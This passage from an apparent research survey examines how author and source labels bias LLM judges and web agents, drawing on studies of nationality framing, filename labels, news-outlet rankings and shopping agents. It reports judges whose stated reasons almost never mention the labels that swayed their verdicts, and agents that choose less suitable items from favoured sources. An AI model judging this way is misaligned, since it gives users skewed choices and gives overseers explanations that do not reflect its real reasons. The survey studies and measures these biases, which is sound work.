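The labels in these experiments named no particular model, which separates self-preference from the effect of a model's reputation. Saraf and colleagues used real names in 2025 and, according to Chae and colleagues, found that the name Claude raised scores from several judges and the name Gemini lowered them. Claude therefore appeared to favor its own work and Gemini to be harsh on its own, although both results may only have reflected how the judges rated the two names.

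Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, also tested nationalities. Four models (o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) each wrote 50 short statements on each of 24 contested topics, such as lockdowns and the war in Ukraine. Each model then rated its agreement with all 4,800 statements from 0% to 100%. It rated every statement once without a source and nine times with sources such as "a person", "a person from China", "an LLM" or one of the four models, which gave 192,000 ratings in total.

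When no source was named, average agreement was above 90% for every combination of judge and writer, so a label could lower the ratings much more than it could raise them. Taiwan's sovereignty was the most divisive topic, and DeepSeek Reasoner's average agreement with Grok 2's statements about it was only 56%.

All four models agreed less with a statement when the prompt attributed it to a person from China. DeepSeek Reasoner, itself a Chinese model, had the largest drop, at 6.2 percentage points across all topics. Two of the models had much larger drops for international relations.

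| Judge | Change for "a person from China", international relations |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek Reasoner | −24.4 |
| Grok 2 | −14.2 |
| Mistral | −4.5 (not significant) |
| o3-mini | −2.6 |

DeepSeek Reasoner rated a statement supporting Taiwan's independence 85% when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China". It explained that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle, under which Taiwan is part of China. Grok 2's rating of a statement in favour of universal public healthcare fell from 95% to 0% when the statement was attributed to "a person from the USA", because it didn't fit the American system.

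Germani and Spitale conclude that the models compare a statement with what they expect someone from the author's stated country to think. This is different from disliking the country, and it fits the results for the war in Gaza, where attributing statements to a Chinese author slightly raised DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement. The ratings measure agreement rather than quality, so a model judging essays on style might react differently. But a system that used these ratings to filter opinions would penalise people who disagree with their own government.

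Their results for models' own names differ from those of Chae and colleagues. Three of the four models agreed slightly less with statements when the prompt named them as the author. The direction could also vary by topic for a single model. Mistral's agreement with statements about the origin of COVID-19 was 98% under its own name and about 95% under the other models' names. The effect of telling a judge that a text is its own therefore depends on what it is rating.

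### The same text under different filenames

A filename can act as a label. In 2026, leading economics journals began using an AI tool to check manuscripts before publication, which led the economist Sergey Popov to ask whether a file's name could affect its assessment. In *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026), he gave GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon four texts he had written and asked them to score the quality of the writing from 0 to 10.

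Each text appeared under six labels: "Document" alone, and "Document" followed by "from Sergey", "from Chen", "from ChatGPT", "from Claude" or "from Gemini". Each judge scored every combination of text and label 152 times, giving 10,944 scores in all.

The average effects were small. GPT-6.1 Sol scored texts 0.09 points lower under the three AI names than under the plain name and "Sergey". Gemini 4 Argon scored them 0.20 points lower, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored them 0.12 points higher. No judge favored its own name over its rivals' names by more than 0.05 points. The effects on single texts were often much larger, and some went in opposite directions.

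| Text | Claude Sonnet 5.5: "Claude" compared with rival AI names | Gemini 4 Argon: "Chen" compared with "Sergey" |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching assignment | −0.09 | −0.11 |
| Part of a book | −0.56 | −0.35 |
| Article on Welsh junior chess | −0.49 | +0.01 |
| Exam answer | +0.75 | +0.24 |
| Average | −0.10 | −0.05 |

With so many repetitions, chance can't explain the larger differences. The name on a particular text could raise or lower its score by more than half a point, even though names barely changed the average scores. All 10,944 scores lay between 2.5 and 6.8, so half a point is a considerable part of the range the judges used.

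The effect of a name also depends on how the judge sees it. The service Popov used removes the names of uploaded files, so he put the filename in the prompt as text. With this setup, naming the exam answer after Claude raised the average score Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave it from 3.56 to 4.25. In a small check where the model opened the files itself, the same name lowered the score from 4.77 to 4.49.

Four texts are too few to show how common such reversals are, so Popov ran a second study with 90. Three model families each wrote a text for the same 30 briefs, and each of the three judges scored every text 12 times under each of eight names, for a total of 25,920 scores. All three judges scored texts 0.11 to 0.13 points lower under AI names than under human names, although Claude Sonnet 5.5 had on average scored texts higher under AI names in the first study.

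Popov also estimated what share of the variation caused by names was the same for every text. It was a little over 60% for GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon but only 18% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, so most of the effect of a name on Claude Sonnet 5.5's scores depended on the text.

The second study also allows a comparison between self-preference and the effect of a label. When the texts carried no author's name, GPT-6.1 Sol scored its own family's texts 0.34 points higher than expected and Gemini 4 Argon 0.55 points higher, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored its own family's texts 0.28 points lower. The expected scores account for how strict each judge is and how good each family's writing is, but this adjustment is rough because there were only three judges and three writers. Labeling these texts with the judge's own family name instead of a rival's changed the score by 0.16 points for Gemini 4 Argon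 and by only 0.02 for each of the other two.

The text itself affected verdicts more than the label did in Popov's study, whereas in the study of story elements the label mattered and the actual source didn't. This may be because Popov's judges read whole texts, each in its writer's own style, while the story elements had no style to recognise. Hiding the author's name removes the effect of a label but not a preference that comes from the text.

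### What the judge's reasons leave out

Many judges give a short reason for each verdict, which might reveal whether a label influenced them. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, tested this with six judges, all now outdated. The judges compared 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. A sentence at the end of the prompt described each author, for example as a human or a large language model, and the researchers then swapped the descriptions.

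The table shows the results for stories. A shift of 45 means that the judge chose the first story 45 percentage points more often when it was labeled "human" and the second "LLM" than when the labels were swapped. "Mentioned" is the share of reasons that refer to the label.

| Judge | Human over LLM: shift | Mentioned | Educated over uneducated: shift | Mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% | 8 | 1.5% |
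| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7 | 0% | 19 | 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 45 | 1.5% | 35 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 25 | 0% | 74 | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25 | 0% | 65 | 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 11 | 0% | 46 | 5.5% |

In the test of human and LLM labels, about three of Gemma 3 27B's 200 reasons mentioned who wrote the story. Across both kinds of text, this label came up in at most 2% of any judge's reasons.

Marioriyad and colleagues conclude that judges rank authors in the order expert, human, LLM, unknown. The evidence is strongest for the preference for humans over LLMs, at least for stories. Placing experts first is based on GPT-4o's verdicts about factual answers, where the label "expert" produced a shift of 18 points over "unknown", compared with 7 for "human". The preference for LLMs over unknown authors was only 2 to 4 points in the two judges with published figures, a difference that could easily be due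 to chance with 100 pairs.

The judge's stated reasons don't reveal the effect of the labels, partly because of how the judge produces them. The prompt told the model to give its chosen answer first and its reason second, so it had already settled on a verdict when it began to explain it. The prompt for factual answers also suggested correctness and clarity as grounds. Nearly every answer has some merit that the model can cite, so it may praise the first answer's clarity under one set of labels and the second answer's accuracy under the other. Both comments may be true, and only a comparison of the two verdicts shows that the labels decided the outcome.

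Mentioning a label in the reasons for a verdict doesn't prove that the label influenced it either. On factual questions, Qwen3 235B referred to the authors' ethnicity in 46% of its reasons, but swapping those labels shifted its choices by only 3 points. It mentioned the answers' dates in 57% of its reasons, and swapping the dates shifted its choices by 32 points. Reading the reasons can sometimes uncover a label effect, as it did when DeepSeek Reasoner openly named the cause of its 0% for the statement on Taiwan. But if the reasons don't mention the label, a tester still has to swap it and ask again.

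## Asking a model to rank sources, and inferring the ranking from its choices

Swapping labels on the same text can also reveal whether a model prefers some sources to others, but it is simpler to ask the model which source is better. Khan and colleagues call asking the model "direct evaluation" and swapping labels "indirect evaluation". They used both on twelve models from six developers, with four sets of sources.

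| Set | Sources | Direct evaluation asks about | Indirect evaluation offers a choice between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political news | 60 US-focused outlets, 20 each from left, right and centre | Journalistic standards | Two stories about the same event |
| World news | 60 outlets, 20 each from the US, Europe and China | Journalistic standards | Two stories about the same event |
| Research | 50 journals and conferences from five fields | Quality of published papers | Two rewordings of the same title and abstract |
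| Shops | 70 online platforms from eight regions | Quality and reliability | Two identical product listings |

Ten of the models have between 1 and 15 billion parameters. The other two are GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-4.1 Nano, whose sizes OpenAI hasn't published. All are far weaker than today's leading models.

### Both methods on one pair of outlets

In direct evaluation, the prompt tells the model to act as an experienced journalist and gives it only the names of two sources, such as Reuters and Newsweek from the political set. The model can't declare a tie. It has to answer "Source 1" or "Source 2" and then add a short explanation.

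For the indirect evaluation, Khan and colleagues had a ChatGPT model write two versions of each of 25 stories, including one about a Macklemore concert in Chicago cut short by rain. They then told the model being evaluated to act as a news editor, showed it both versions of a story with an outlet's name on each, and asked which one it would prefer to publish.

The two versions have different headlines and wording, so one may be slightly better, and the model may also favour one position in the prompt. Four prompts are enough to balance both effects.

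| Prompt | Shown first | Shown second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Version A, from Reuters | Version B, from Newsweek |
| 2 | Version A, from Newsweek | Version B, from Reuters |
| 3 | Version B, from Reuters | Version A, from Newsweek |
| 4 | Version B, from Newsweek | Version A, from Reuters |

A model that always picks the first story, or always picks version A, will choose Reuters in two of the four prompts, while one that always picks the story labelled Reuters will choose it in all four. With 25 stories there are 100 choices, and if the model picks Reuters in 70 of them, it leans towards Reuters. Repeating this for every pair of outlets gives the preference percentages used to build the indirect ranking, and Kendall's tau then measures how closely that ranking agrees with the direct one.

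### Consistent answers and strong preferences

Khan and colleagues measure how strong a model's preferences are by the spread (standard deviation) of its preference percentages. The spread is 0 if every source wins half its comparisons. It is 29.5, close to the maximum, if the sources follow a strict order, where the top source wins every comparison, the second loses only to the first, and so on. The table shows five of the models.

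| Model | Political news: direct | Political news: indirect | Shops: direct | Shops: indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 29.0 | 18.1 | 27.9 | 18.3 |
| Phi-4 (15 billion) | 29.2 | 19.6 | 28.1 | 20.2 |
| Ministral (8 billion) | 28.5 | 16.9 | 28.8 | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion) | 27.7 | 7.6 | 5.4 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion) | 6.7 | 10.7 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

The direct spread was larger in 43 of 48 cases across twelve models and four sets. Khan and colleagues conclude that models have stronger preferences when asked directly.

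However, a spread near 29 shows only that a model's answers fit a single order. The researchers ran every model at temperature 0, where a 51% leaning produces the same answer as a 99% leaning. The two options in direct evaluation differ only in the names and their order, but in indirect evaluation the wording of the stories can also tip the choice, so the spread would probably be smaller even if the model's leaning towards each outlet were the same in both evaluations.

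The shopping test had no such differences in wording, because both listings gave the same product, price and description. Apart from the platform's name, only a listing's position could affect the choice, and for several models position seems to have mattered more. Ministral put 70 platforms into an almost perfect order when asked about them, but the platform hardly affected which product it chose. For the two smallest models, every platform was chosen in exactly half its comparisons, as would happen if the model always picked the same position.

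How well the two rankings agreed varied widely by model and type of source, so Khan and colleagues advise testing a model under conditions close to its actual use. Some of the disagreement is unsurprising, because a model with an indirect spread of 0.4 barely has an indirect ranking to compare. The disagreement may also reflect the prompts, since one is about the general quality of a journal's papers and the other is about which of two papers suits a university seminar.

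Khan and colleagues also report that larger models have stronger preferences, but their results support a narrower claim, that very small models often have weak preferences. On political news, the indirect spread rose from 7.6 to 21.1 between the small and large versions of Qwen2.5, and from 10.7 to 19.0 between those of Llama. But Mistral's 12-billion-parameter model had a spread of only 10.3, compared with 16.9 for its 8-billion one. GPT-4.1 Nano had a larger spread than GPT-4.1 Mini, and on research venues the smaller Qwen2.5 had twice the spread of the larger. Two models built on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama, but trained differently afterwards, had spreads of 19.0 and 4.1.

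Models with strong preferences largely agreed on the ranking, even when they came from different developers. Khan and colleagues suggest that this is because they were trained on much the same web pages.

### Subject, handles and credentials

A direct ranking gives each source one place, but how good a source is can depend on the subject. In the indirect tests, papers labelled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* won 96% of comparisons about health and 19% of those about computer vision. The electronics retailer Best Buy won 97% of comparisons for electronics and 51% for groceries. The subject mattered less for news outlets, perhaps because most cover many subjects.

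These shifts look sensible, since a medical journal has little standing in computer vision. Some results are harder to defend. For papers on computational linguistics, *Symmetry*, a journal of physics and mathematics, ranked above the field's workshop on machine translation. Khan and colleagues suggest that models may be ranking venues by general prestige or may have limited information about some of them.

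The form of a source's name also affects its ranking. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its full name, but only 53% under its X handle, "@apfactcheck". An unrecognised label would score about 50%, so Nano probably didn't connect the handle with the organisation. The outlet's website address didn't cause the same drop. In general, a source's name, website and handles produced similar rankings when they looked alike. Khan and colleagues warn that an impostor could exploit this by choosing a handle that resembles a trusted name.

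In another test, the researchers replaced the source's name with a credential, such as its number of followers, founding year or h5-index. (A journal has an h5-index of 100 if 100 of its articles from the past five years have at least 100 citations each.) All the models favoured a higher h5-index under both methods. Follower counts gave mixed results. GPT-4.1 Mini ranked sources higher if they had fewer followers on X when asked directly, but leaned towards sources with more followers when choosing between stories.

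Khan and colleagues call some of these preferences irrational. That is debatable for follower counts, because popularity is weak evidence of journalistic standards and a model could reasonably ignore it. The results for age show a clearer fault, because models ranked outlets differently depending on whether the prompt gave the founding year or the number of years since founding, even though either can be calculated from the other.

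### Comparing direct ratings with experts' ratings

Researchers can check a direct ranking against experts' opinions, at least for news. In *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, Yang and Menczer (2023, last revised 2025) had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta rate the credibility of 7,523 news websites from 0 to 1. The prompt gave only the site's address, and the models could answer −1 if they didn't know the site. The expert ratings came from a list that combines six sets, including one from NewsGuard, a company that reviews news sites.

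The models agreed with one another much more than with the experts. On the 3,077 sites that all nine rated, the average rank correlation was 0.79 between two models and 0.50 between a model and the experts. Very roughly, two models would put four out of five pairs of sites in the same order, while a model and the experts would agree on two out of three. The older GPT-3.5 also scored 0.50 against the experts, so newer models were not clearly better. Agreement between models, including the agreement that Khan and colleagues found, is therefore poor evidence that their ranking is right.

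Among each developer's models, the larger ones more often declined to rate a site, while the smaller ones made more mistakes. Five of the nine models mistook the American Lyme Disease Foundation's website for that of the Animal Legal Defense Fund, which has the same initials. Forcing a model to choose between two outlets hides this kind of missing information, because it has to pick one even if it has no information about either.

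Yang and Menczer also compared the ratings of sites with left-leaning and right-leaning audiences. Relative to the experts, seven of the nine models rated the left-leaning sites significantly more generously. When the prompt told a model to identify as a Republican, the bias changed direction in all nine. So a stated rating depends partly on the role in the prompt, and Khan and colleagues' direct prompt also assigns a role, "independent journalist".

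The experts' ratings may themselves be politically slanted, so *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans* (Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt) compares models' ratings of 47 outlets with both expert ratings and surveys of people from different political camps.

### Stated and revealed preferences

Economists distinguish what people say they want (stated preferences) from what their choices imply (revealed preferences). The two often differ, because stating a preference commits a person to nothing and can reflect an ideal. Someone may say they prefer serious newspapers but mostly click on celebrity news. Direct evaluation collects a model's stated preferences, while indirect evaluation is meant to infer its revealed ones.

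Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) made this comparison for types of source in *Whose Facts Win?* They gave 13 open models two tables that described the same invented person, place or product but differed on one fact, such as a nationality. They attributed the tables to invented government agencies, newspapers, private people or social media users, so the models couldn't have learned anything about the particular sources.

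The researchers measured how far naming the sources changed the probability $P(A)$ of the answer in table A:

$$\text{source preference}=P(A\mid\text{sources named})-P(A\mid\text{no sources named})$$

A model might give the answer "French" a probability of 55% when no sources are shown. If that rises to 70% when a government agency gives that answer and a social media user gives the rival one, the model's preference for the agency is 15 percentage points. Subtracting the first probability removes any preference the model already had for that answer or its position.

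Most models trusted governments most, then newspapers, then individuals. Schuster and colleagues also asked the models directly which source was more credible, and the answers usually favored the same source as the models' choices between facts. Of 195 combinations of model and source types, 139 showed a significantly stronger preference in the same direction when the model was asked directly, and 38 (about one in five) showed a significant preference in the opposite direction. For example, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 70B sided with younger people over older ones when choosing between facts, but rated older people as more credible when asked.

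Wider studies of values have also found gaps between models' general answers and their specific choices. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) asked models 23 general questions and then posed specific situations. (This Gu is not the first author of the survey on LLM judges.) GPT-4.1 said it was acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. It also chose to swerve a car into one person to save five, but not into two. The share of answers that followed a given principle differed between the general questions and the specific situations by an average of 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

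Some of the differences between the model's general answers and its specific choices aren't inconsistencies. Someone who accepts one death to save five people hasn't agreed to accept two deaths to save them. Also, some of the general questions weren't about the model's own preferences, such as whether people care more about looks than money when choosing a partner.

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection in *AI Revealed Preferences*. They argue that a hypothetical choice isn't a revealed preference because it has no consequences. In their tests, 20 models chose between two tasks and then had to do the one they chose. Most were more inclined to pick the shorter task when the work was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative.

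By that standard, Khan and colleagues' indirect evaluation is a borderline case. Nobody publishes the story the model picks, but the model does make a selection, as an agent does when it chooses news or products for someone. The test is less realistic in other ways. For instance, an agent rarely has to choose between exactly two versions of the same story.

### Allowing the model not to choose

Most of these tests force the model to pick a side, which may create a preference where there is none. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) used forced choices and reported that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries more than in others. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Ariba Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) repeated the comparison with rating scales. GPT-4o again favoured some countries on a four-point scale without a midpoint, but it chose "No preference" for every pair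 when a five-point scale included that option.

This result has two possible explanations, and the neutral answers alone aren't enough to decide between them. The four-point scale may have produced a ranking where GPT-4o had no preference, or GPT-4o may have a slight preference but have learned to answer sensitive questions neutrally. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of models' taste in films, appeals to the second explanation to defend forced choices, arguing that training teaches models to hedge and that only a forced choice gets past the hedging.

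A forced choice can still show some indifference if the tester balances the order. Mazeika and colleagues found that models often handle a choice between equally attractive options by always answering "A", which averages to 50–50 over both orders. The two smallest models showed the same pattern in the shopping test. But *Randomness, Not Representation* also presented each pair of countries in both orders, so always picking the same position can't explain the hierarchy that its four-point scale produced.

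Adding a neutral option may change rankings of sources less. Schuster and colleagues repeated their test with a third answer, "Can't be answered", which is arguably correct when two invented sources contradict each other. Nine of the 13 models gave it an average probability of about 12% or less, and the other four gave it 40% to 56%. Eleven models still ranked the four types of source in the same order. This is good evidence that the forced choice didn't create the order for these models, but weaker evidence about models that almost always abstain when they can.

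Models that often stay neutral can leave a researcher with little to compare. Gu, Wang and Han left Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the third model in *Alignment Revisited*, out of their results because it stayed neutral on 84% of the general questions.

Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tested directly how neutral answers affect the gap. They ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in two ways for each of 24 models. They got one ranking by asking the model which of two values mattered more, and inferred the other from its choices in 3,000 dilemmas. Where models could answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends", the researchers left those answers out of the rankings.

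| Neutral answers allowed | Agreement between the two rankings |
|---|---|
| In neither test | Varied widely between models |
| Only when asked about values | Higher, for example from about 0.2 to 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| In both tests | Near zero or negative for many models |

When models can decline to compare two values, their remaining answers reflect their clearer preferences, which better match their choices in dilemmas. When they can also decline to choose in the dilemmas, many do so nearly every time. The ranking inferred from their choices then rests on few choices, so a near-zero correlation with the stated ranking may reflect a lack of data more than a conflict between what a model says and does. The same model can appear consistent or inconsistent depending on which answers the tester allows.

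Neither of Khan and colleagues' methods allowed a tie, so some of the disagreement between their direct and indirect rankings may come from pairs of sources that the model would have called equal. But an agent that can show only one source has to choose, so even a slight preference will decide what the user sees.

### How much quality a preference outweighs

When a model must choose between two equally good items, something other than quality decides the choice. If one source wins consistently after the tester has balanced the order and wording, the model prefers that source. This result doesn't show how much better the other source's item would have to be to win.

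Suppose a model scores two items, adds one bonus if an item comes from the preferred source and another if it is listed first, and picks the item with the higher total. The table shows how often the preferred source wins when the items are equally good and each appears first half the time.

| Bonus for the source | Bonus for being first | Preferred source wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 50% |
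| 1.5 | 1 | 100% |
| 0.01 | 0 | 100% |

A source that wins every time may have a bonus of 1.5 or only 0.01. If it wins half the time, it may have no bonus, or one smaller than the advantage of coming first. Position bias can therefore hide a real preference, and Schuster and colleagues found that models with more position bias tended to show weaker source preferences. So Ministral's spread of 0.4 for shops doesn't prove that it has no preference among them.

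One way to measure how strongly a model prefers a source is to give the less trusted source an advantage and see whether the model switches to it. Schuster and colleagues showed models a social media user's table twice and a government agency's conflicting table once. The repetition added no evidence, but all 13 models, which had consistently preferred governments, now favoured the social media user.

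A finer measurement would change the quality of one item in small steps. A tester could keep the name Reuters on one story and make that story worse, first removing a quotation, then removing a date, then adding an error, until the model switched to the story from Newsweek. The point where it switched would show how much lost quality the Reuters name can make up for.

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) applied this design to values. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 statements about possible outcomes, from least to most desirable, and had models compare every version with 30 other statements. A consistent model should never choose a better version less often than a worse one. GPT-5.4 met this standard in 41% of the comparisons without reasoning and 59% with it. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini met it in 54% without reasoning and 74% with it.

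The standard is strict, because a single small dip among the seven steps counts as a failure. Even so, the results suggest that a test with news stories might not find a single switching point. A model could reject Reuters after one cut and choose it again after the next, so a tester would need to use many stories and report a range.

Equivalent items are best for detecting a source preference, but only unequal items can show how much it harms the user. When Song and colleagues compared unequal items, the one that met fewer of the user's requirements still won about two-thirds of the time if it came from a preferred source and the other came from a disfavoured one.

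## Source preferences when the items really differ

In a real search, items from different sources are rarely equivalent. Two articles about the same event can differ in accuracy and style, and two hotels can differ in price and location. An agent that keeps choosing one source may therefore be choosing better items, so researchers have to separate the effect of the source's name from the effects of these other differences.

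### News articles with swapped names

Khan and colleagues used real articles from AllSides, a website that collects coverage of the same event from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. They report 3,855 events with three articles each, but their appendix counts 3,855 articles, which would be only 1,285 events. As in their earlier test, the model acted as a news editor and chose which article to publish. The researchers varied the articles' order so that no leaning benefited from where its article appeared.

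The researchers ran six versions of the test. In one, the model saw only the titles and texts. In another, it also saw the outlets' names, and a third added an instruction not to favour any outlet. In the other three, the researchers swapped names between outlets of different leanings, for example by putting the left-leaning outlet's name on the right-leaning outlet's article.

A model that mostly picks left-leaning outlets could be responding to the articles' content or to the outlets' names, and swapping the names separates the two effects. Suppose a model picks the left-leaning outlet's article 50% of the time, the centrist one 30% and the right-leaning one 20%. The table shows what would happen after the left-leaning and right-leaning outlets exchange names.

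| What the choice depends on | Article by the left-leaning outlet | Article by the right-leaning outlet |
|---|---|---|
| Only the text | 50% | 20% |
| Only the name | 20% | 50% |

If both matter, the results fall somewhere in between.

In the actual test, swapping the outlet names had a large effect on the models' choices, and right-leaning articles did better under the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. Khan and colleagues conclude that the names added to an existing skew against right-leaning articles. Most of the larger models showed this pattern. Smaller models from the same developers chose articles from the three leanings about equally often, which fits their weak preferences in the earlier tests.

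The instruction against bias was to focus on the article's quality and not be "swayed by your preconceived notions about certain news sources." It did little to reduce the skew and sometimes increased it.

The swap shows that names matter, but it doesn't show that politics is the reason. Khan and colleagues' list of right-leaning outlets includes Breitbart and the Epoch Times, while their left-leaning and centrist lists include the Associated Press and Reuters. A model that relied on an outlet's reputation for accuracy could produce much the same pattern without any political preference.

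### Citations in generated answers

Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, studied a task closer to what AI search engines do. Five models answered 1,340 questions about events from 2024. For each question, a model received one passage from a left-leaning outlet and one from a right-leaning outlet, both about 89 words long on average, and wrote an answer that cited the passages it used. The researchers ran every question with the passages in both orders and measured the balance of citations as

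$$\text{citation preference index}=\frac{\text{left citations}-\text{right citations}}{\text{left citations}+\text{right citations}}\times100$$

All five models favored left-leaning passages, with scores from 5.0 for Qwen2.5-7B to 10.64 for Qwen2.5-14B. A score of 10.64 means that 55.3% of citations went to the left-leaning passage and 44.7% to the other, so left-leaning passages received 24% more citations. Dai and colleagues understate this difference when they describe the score as a 10.64% higher likelihood of citing left-leaning sources.

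The passages themselves don't seem to explain this. Human annotators checked 50 of the questions and rated the two passages equally relevant in 94% of cases. Six conventional search methods, which rank texts by how well they match a question, scored between −2.8 and +1.6 on the same passages.

Without the outlets' names, the models' scores fell sharply but stayed slightly above zero. When the names were swapped, the scores fell again by about the same amount. One would expect this if the text and the name contributed separately to the score. For instance, if the text added 2 points and the name 7, the score would be 9 with the true names, 2 without names and −5 with swapped names. Swapping the names changed the conventional search methods' scores by less than two points.

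Dai and colleagues also asked the models to classify passages as left-leaning or right-leaning. The models were right 54% to 64% of the time when given only the text, compared with 50% for guessing, and 81% to 99.8% of the time when given only the outlet's name. Dai and colleagues take this as further evidence that the name drives the citations. The evidence is indirect, because a model could favour a way of writing that is more common on one side without being able to classify it correctly.

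Two instructions to avoid bias made the leaning stronger in nearly all cases. One had the model first analyse each passage for possible political bias, which may have drawn its attention to the feature it was supposed to disregard.

### Choosing between sellers

Instructions worked better when they named a goal. In another study, Khan and colleagues used 59,375 snapshots of products on Amazon's French, German and US sites. Each snapshot listed several sellers of the same product with their prices, customer ratings and delivery times, and the model chose one. Most of the sellers are not widely known, so the study is much more about which features of an offer affect the model's choice than about brand names.

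Without a stated goal, GPT-4.1 Nano chose the cheapest offer 48.4% of the time, and that rose to 70% when the prompt told it to choose by price. With a prompt about delivery speed, it chose the fastest seller 69.3% of the time, up from 53.9%. It still missed the cheapest or fastest offer about three times in ten, and the instructions barely changed what the smallest models chose.

The difference from the news study makes sense because prices are numbers in the prompt that a model can compare. A model told to disregard an outlet's reputation can compare only the quality of the writing, which is much harder to judge.

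The models also chose differently from Amazon's algorithm for picking a default seller, which strongly favours offers that Amazon sells or ships itself. The models gave more weight to price and ratings.

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), examined shopping agents more systematically. They built a mock online shop and varied its listings at random, so that any change in an agent's choices must come from the feature they had varied. A product's position on the page affected the agents' choices. The agents were less likely to choose products with a "sponsored" tag and more likely to choose those with the platform's endorsement. The strength of these effects differed between models. The agents often concentrated their purchases on a few products and ignored others entirely, though these preferences were unstable.

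### Measuring preferences in live searches

In the studies so far, the researchers chose the options given to the model. Song and colleagues instead had 12 agents search the web. The agents, which included GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, handled 4,822 requests: 1,500 for products, 786 for hotels and 2,536 for research papers. An agent wrote a search query and received up to ten results, each with a title, a short extract and a web address. It couldn't open the pages, but it could select any number of results or search again.

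The results differ in quality, so the researchers first looked for pairs that met the same user requirements, such as a hotel in Madrid, breakfast and a pool.

| Result from | In Madrid | Breakfast | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking.com | Yes | Yes | No |
| Expedia | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hotels.com | Yes | No | Yes |

The results from Booking.com and Expedia form a matched pair because they meet the same two of the three requirements. The Hotels.com result also meets two, but not the same two, so it matches neither. Another language model, Qwen3.8-27B, judged which requirements each result met. It was given the titles and extracts but not the web addresses or source names, so any preference it had for certain names couldn't affect the matching.

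Song and colleagues then removed the effect of position by showing the agent the same list several times, each time moving every result down one place and the last one to the top. A list of four results appears as ABCD, DABC, CDAB and BCDA, so each result appears once in every position. If A and B were a matched pair, the researchers checked whether the agent selected A when A came first and whether it selected B when B came first, and did the same for the other three positions. If the agent selected only one of the two at a given position, that result's source won the comparison. If it selected both or neither, the comparison was a tie.

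This method balances each result's position but not which results appear next to it. B nearly always comes right after A, so if A is unusually good, B may look worse in most of the lists. Over thousands of requests, these effects should mostly cancel out, unless one source regularly appears next to another.

Finally, the researchers combined the comparisons using the Bradley–Terry model with ties and gave each source a preference score. A score of +15 means the agent is expected to select the source's items 15 percentage points more often than equally suitable items from an average source. They called a source preferred if its score was significantly above average, disfavoured if it was significantly below, and neutral otherwise, so "neutral" can mean there was too little data to tell.

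A single rating roughly summarizes how a source does against all its rivals. Across pairs of sources, the results predicted from the ratings had a correlation of 0.54 to 0.76 with the actual results, depending on the agent and the type of search.

### Which sources the agents preferred

Song and colleagues report scores for the four most frequent sources in each type of search, which gives 144 combinations of agent and source across 12 agents. In 110 of these, the agent significantly preferred or disfavoured the source, with a median score of +15 for preferred sources and −18 for disfavoured ones. The table shows the lowest and highest scores among the 12 agents.

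| Search | Source | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | Amazon | −6 | +27 |
| Products | Walmart | +11 | +25 |
| Products | eBay | −18 | +23 |
| Products | Target | 0 | +12 |
| Hotels | Tripadvisor | −14 | +5 |
| Hotels | Facebook | −52 | −19 |
| Hotels | Expedia | −21 | −3 |
| Hotels | Booking.com | +6 | +21 |
| Papers | arXiv | +16 | +34 |
| Papers | ScienceDirect | −1 | +18 |
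| Papers | OpenReview | +1 | +29 |
| Papers | Medium | −26 | −5 |

The agents largely agreed about these twelve sources. No agent significantly preferred a source that another disfavoured, except for Amazon and eBay, which GPT-5.4 Nano disfavoured and several others preferred. The agents also treated similar businesses differently. All twelve agents preferred Walmart, but only two preferred Target.

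The figure of 110 out of 144 covers only the most common sources, which had plenty of data. Among all sources with enough matched pairs to rate, about 85% of combinations were neutral.

Some of the strongest preferences may be reasonable. Among the twenty most frequent sources in product searches, most agents disfavoured six, including YouTube, Facebook, Pinterest, Reddit and Instagram. A Facebook post that mentions the right shirt in the right size can meet the same requirements as a shop's listing, but the user may not be able to buy the shirt there. The requirements don't cover whether the user can buy the item, so the method counts an agent's sensible choice of the shop as a source preference. This doesn't explain why agents treat Walmart differently from Target, or Booking.com differently from Expedia.

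### When the more suitable item loses

Song and colleagues tested whether a preference can outweigh suitability by looking at pairs in which one item met all the requirements the other did, plus one more. They counted only decided cases, where the agent selected exactly one of the two. An inversion is a decided case in which the agent selected the less suitable item.

| Source of the less suitable item | Source of the more suitable item | Less suitable item wins |
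|---|---|---|
| Preferred | Disfavoured | 68% |
| Neutral | Neutral | 19% |
| Disfavoured | Preferred | 2% |

These figures are medians across agents and types of search. The 19% is the baseline, which is how often agents chose the less suitable item when both sources were neutral. They may have overlooked a requirement, or the item may have had some other advantage.

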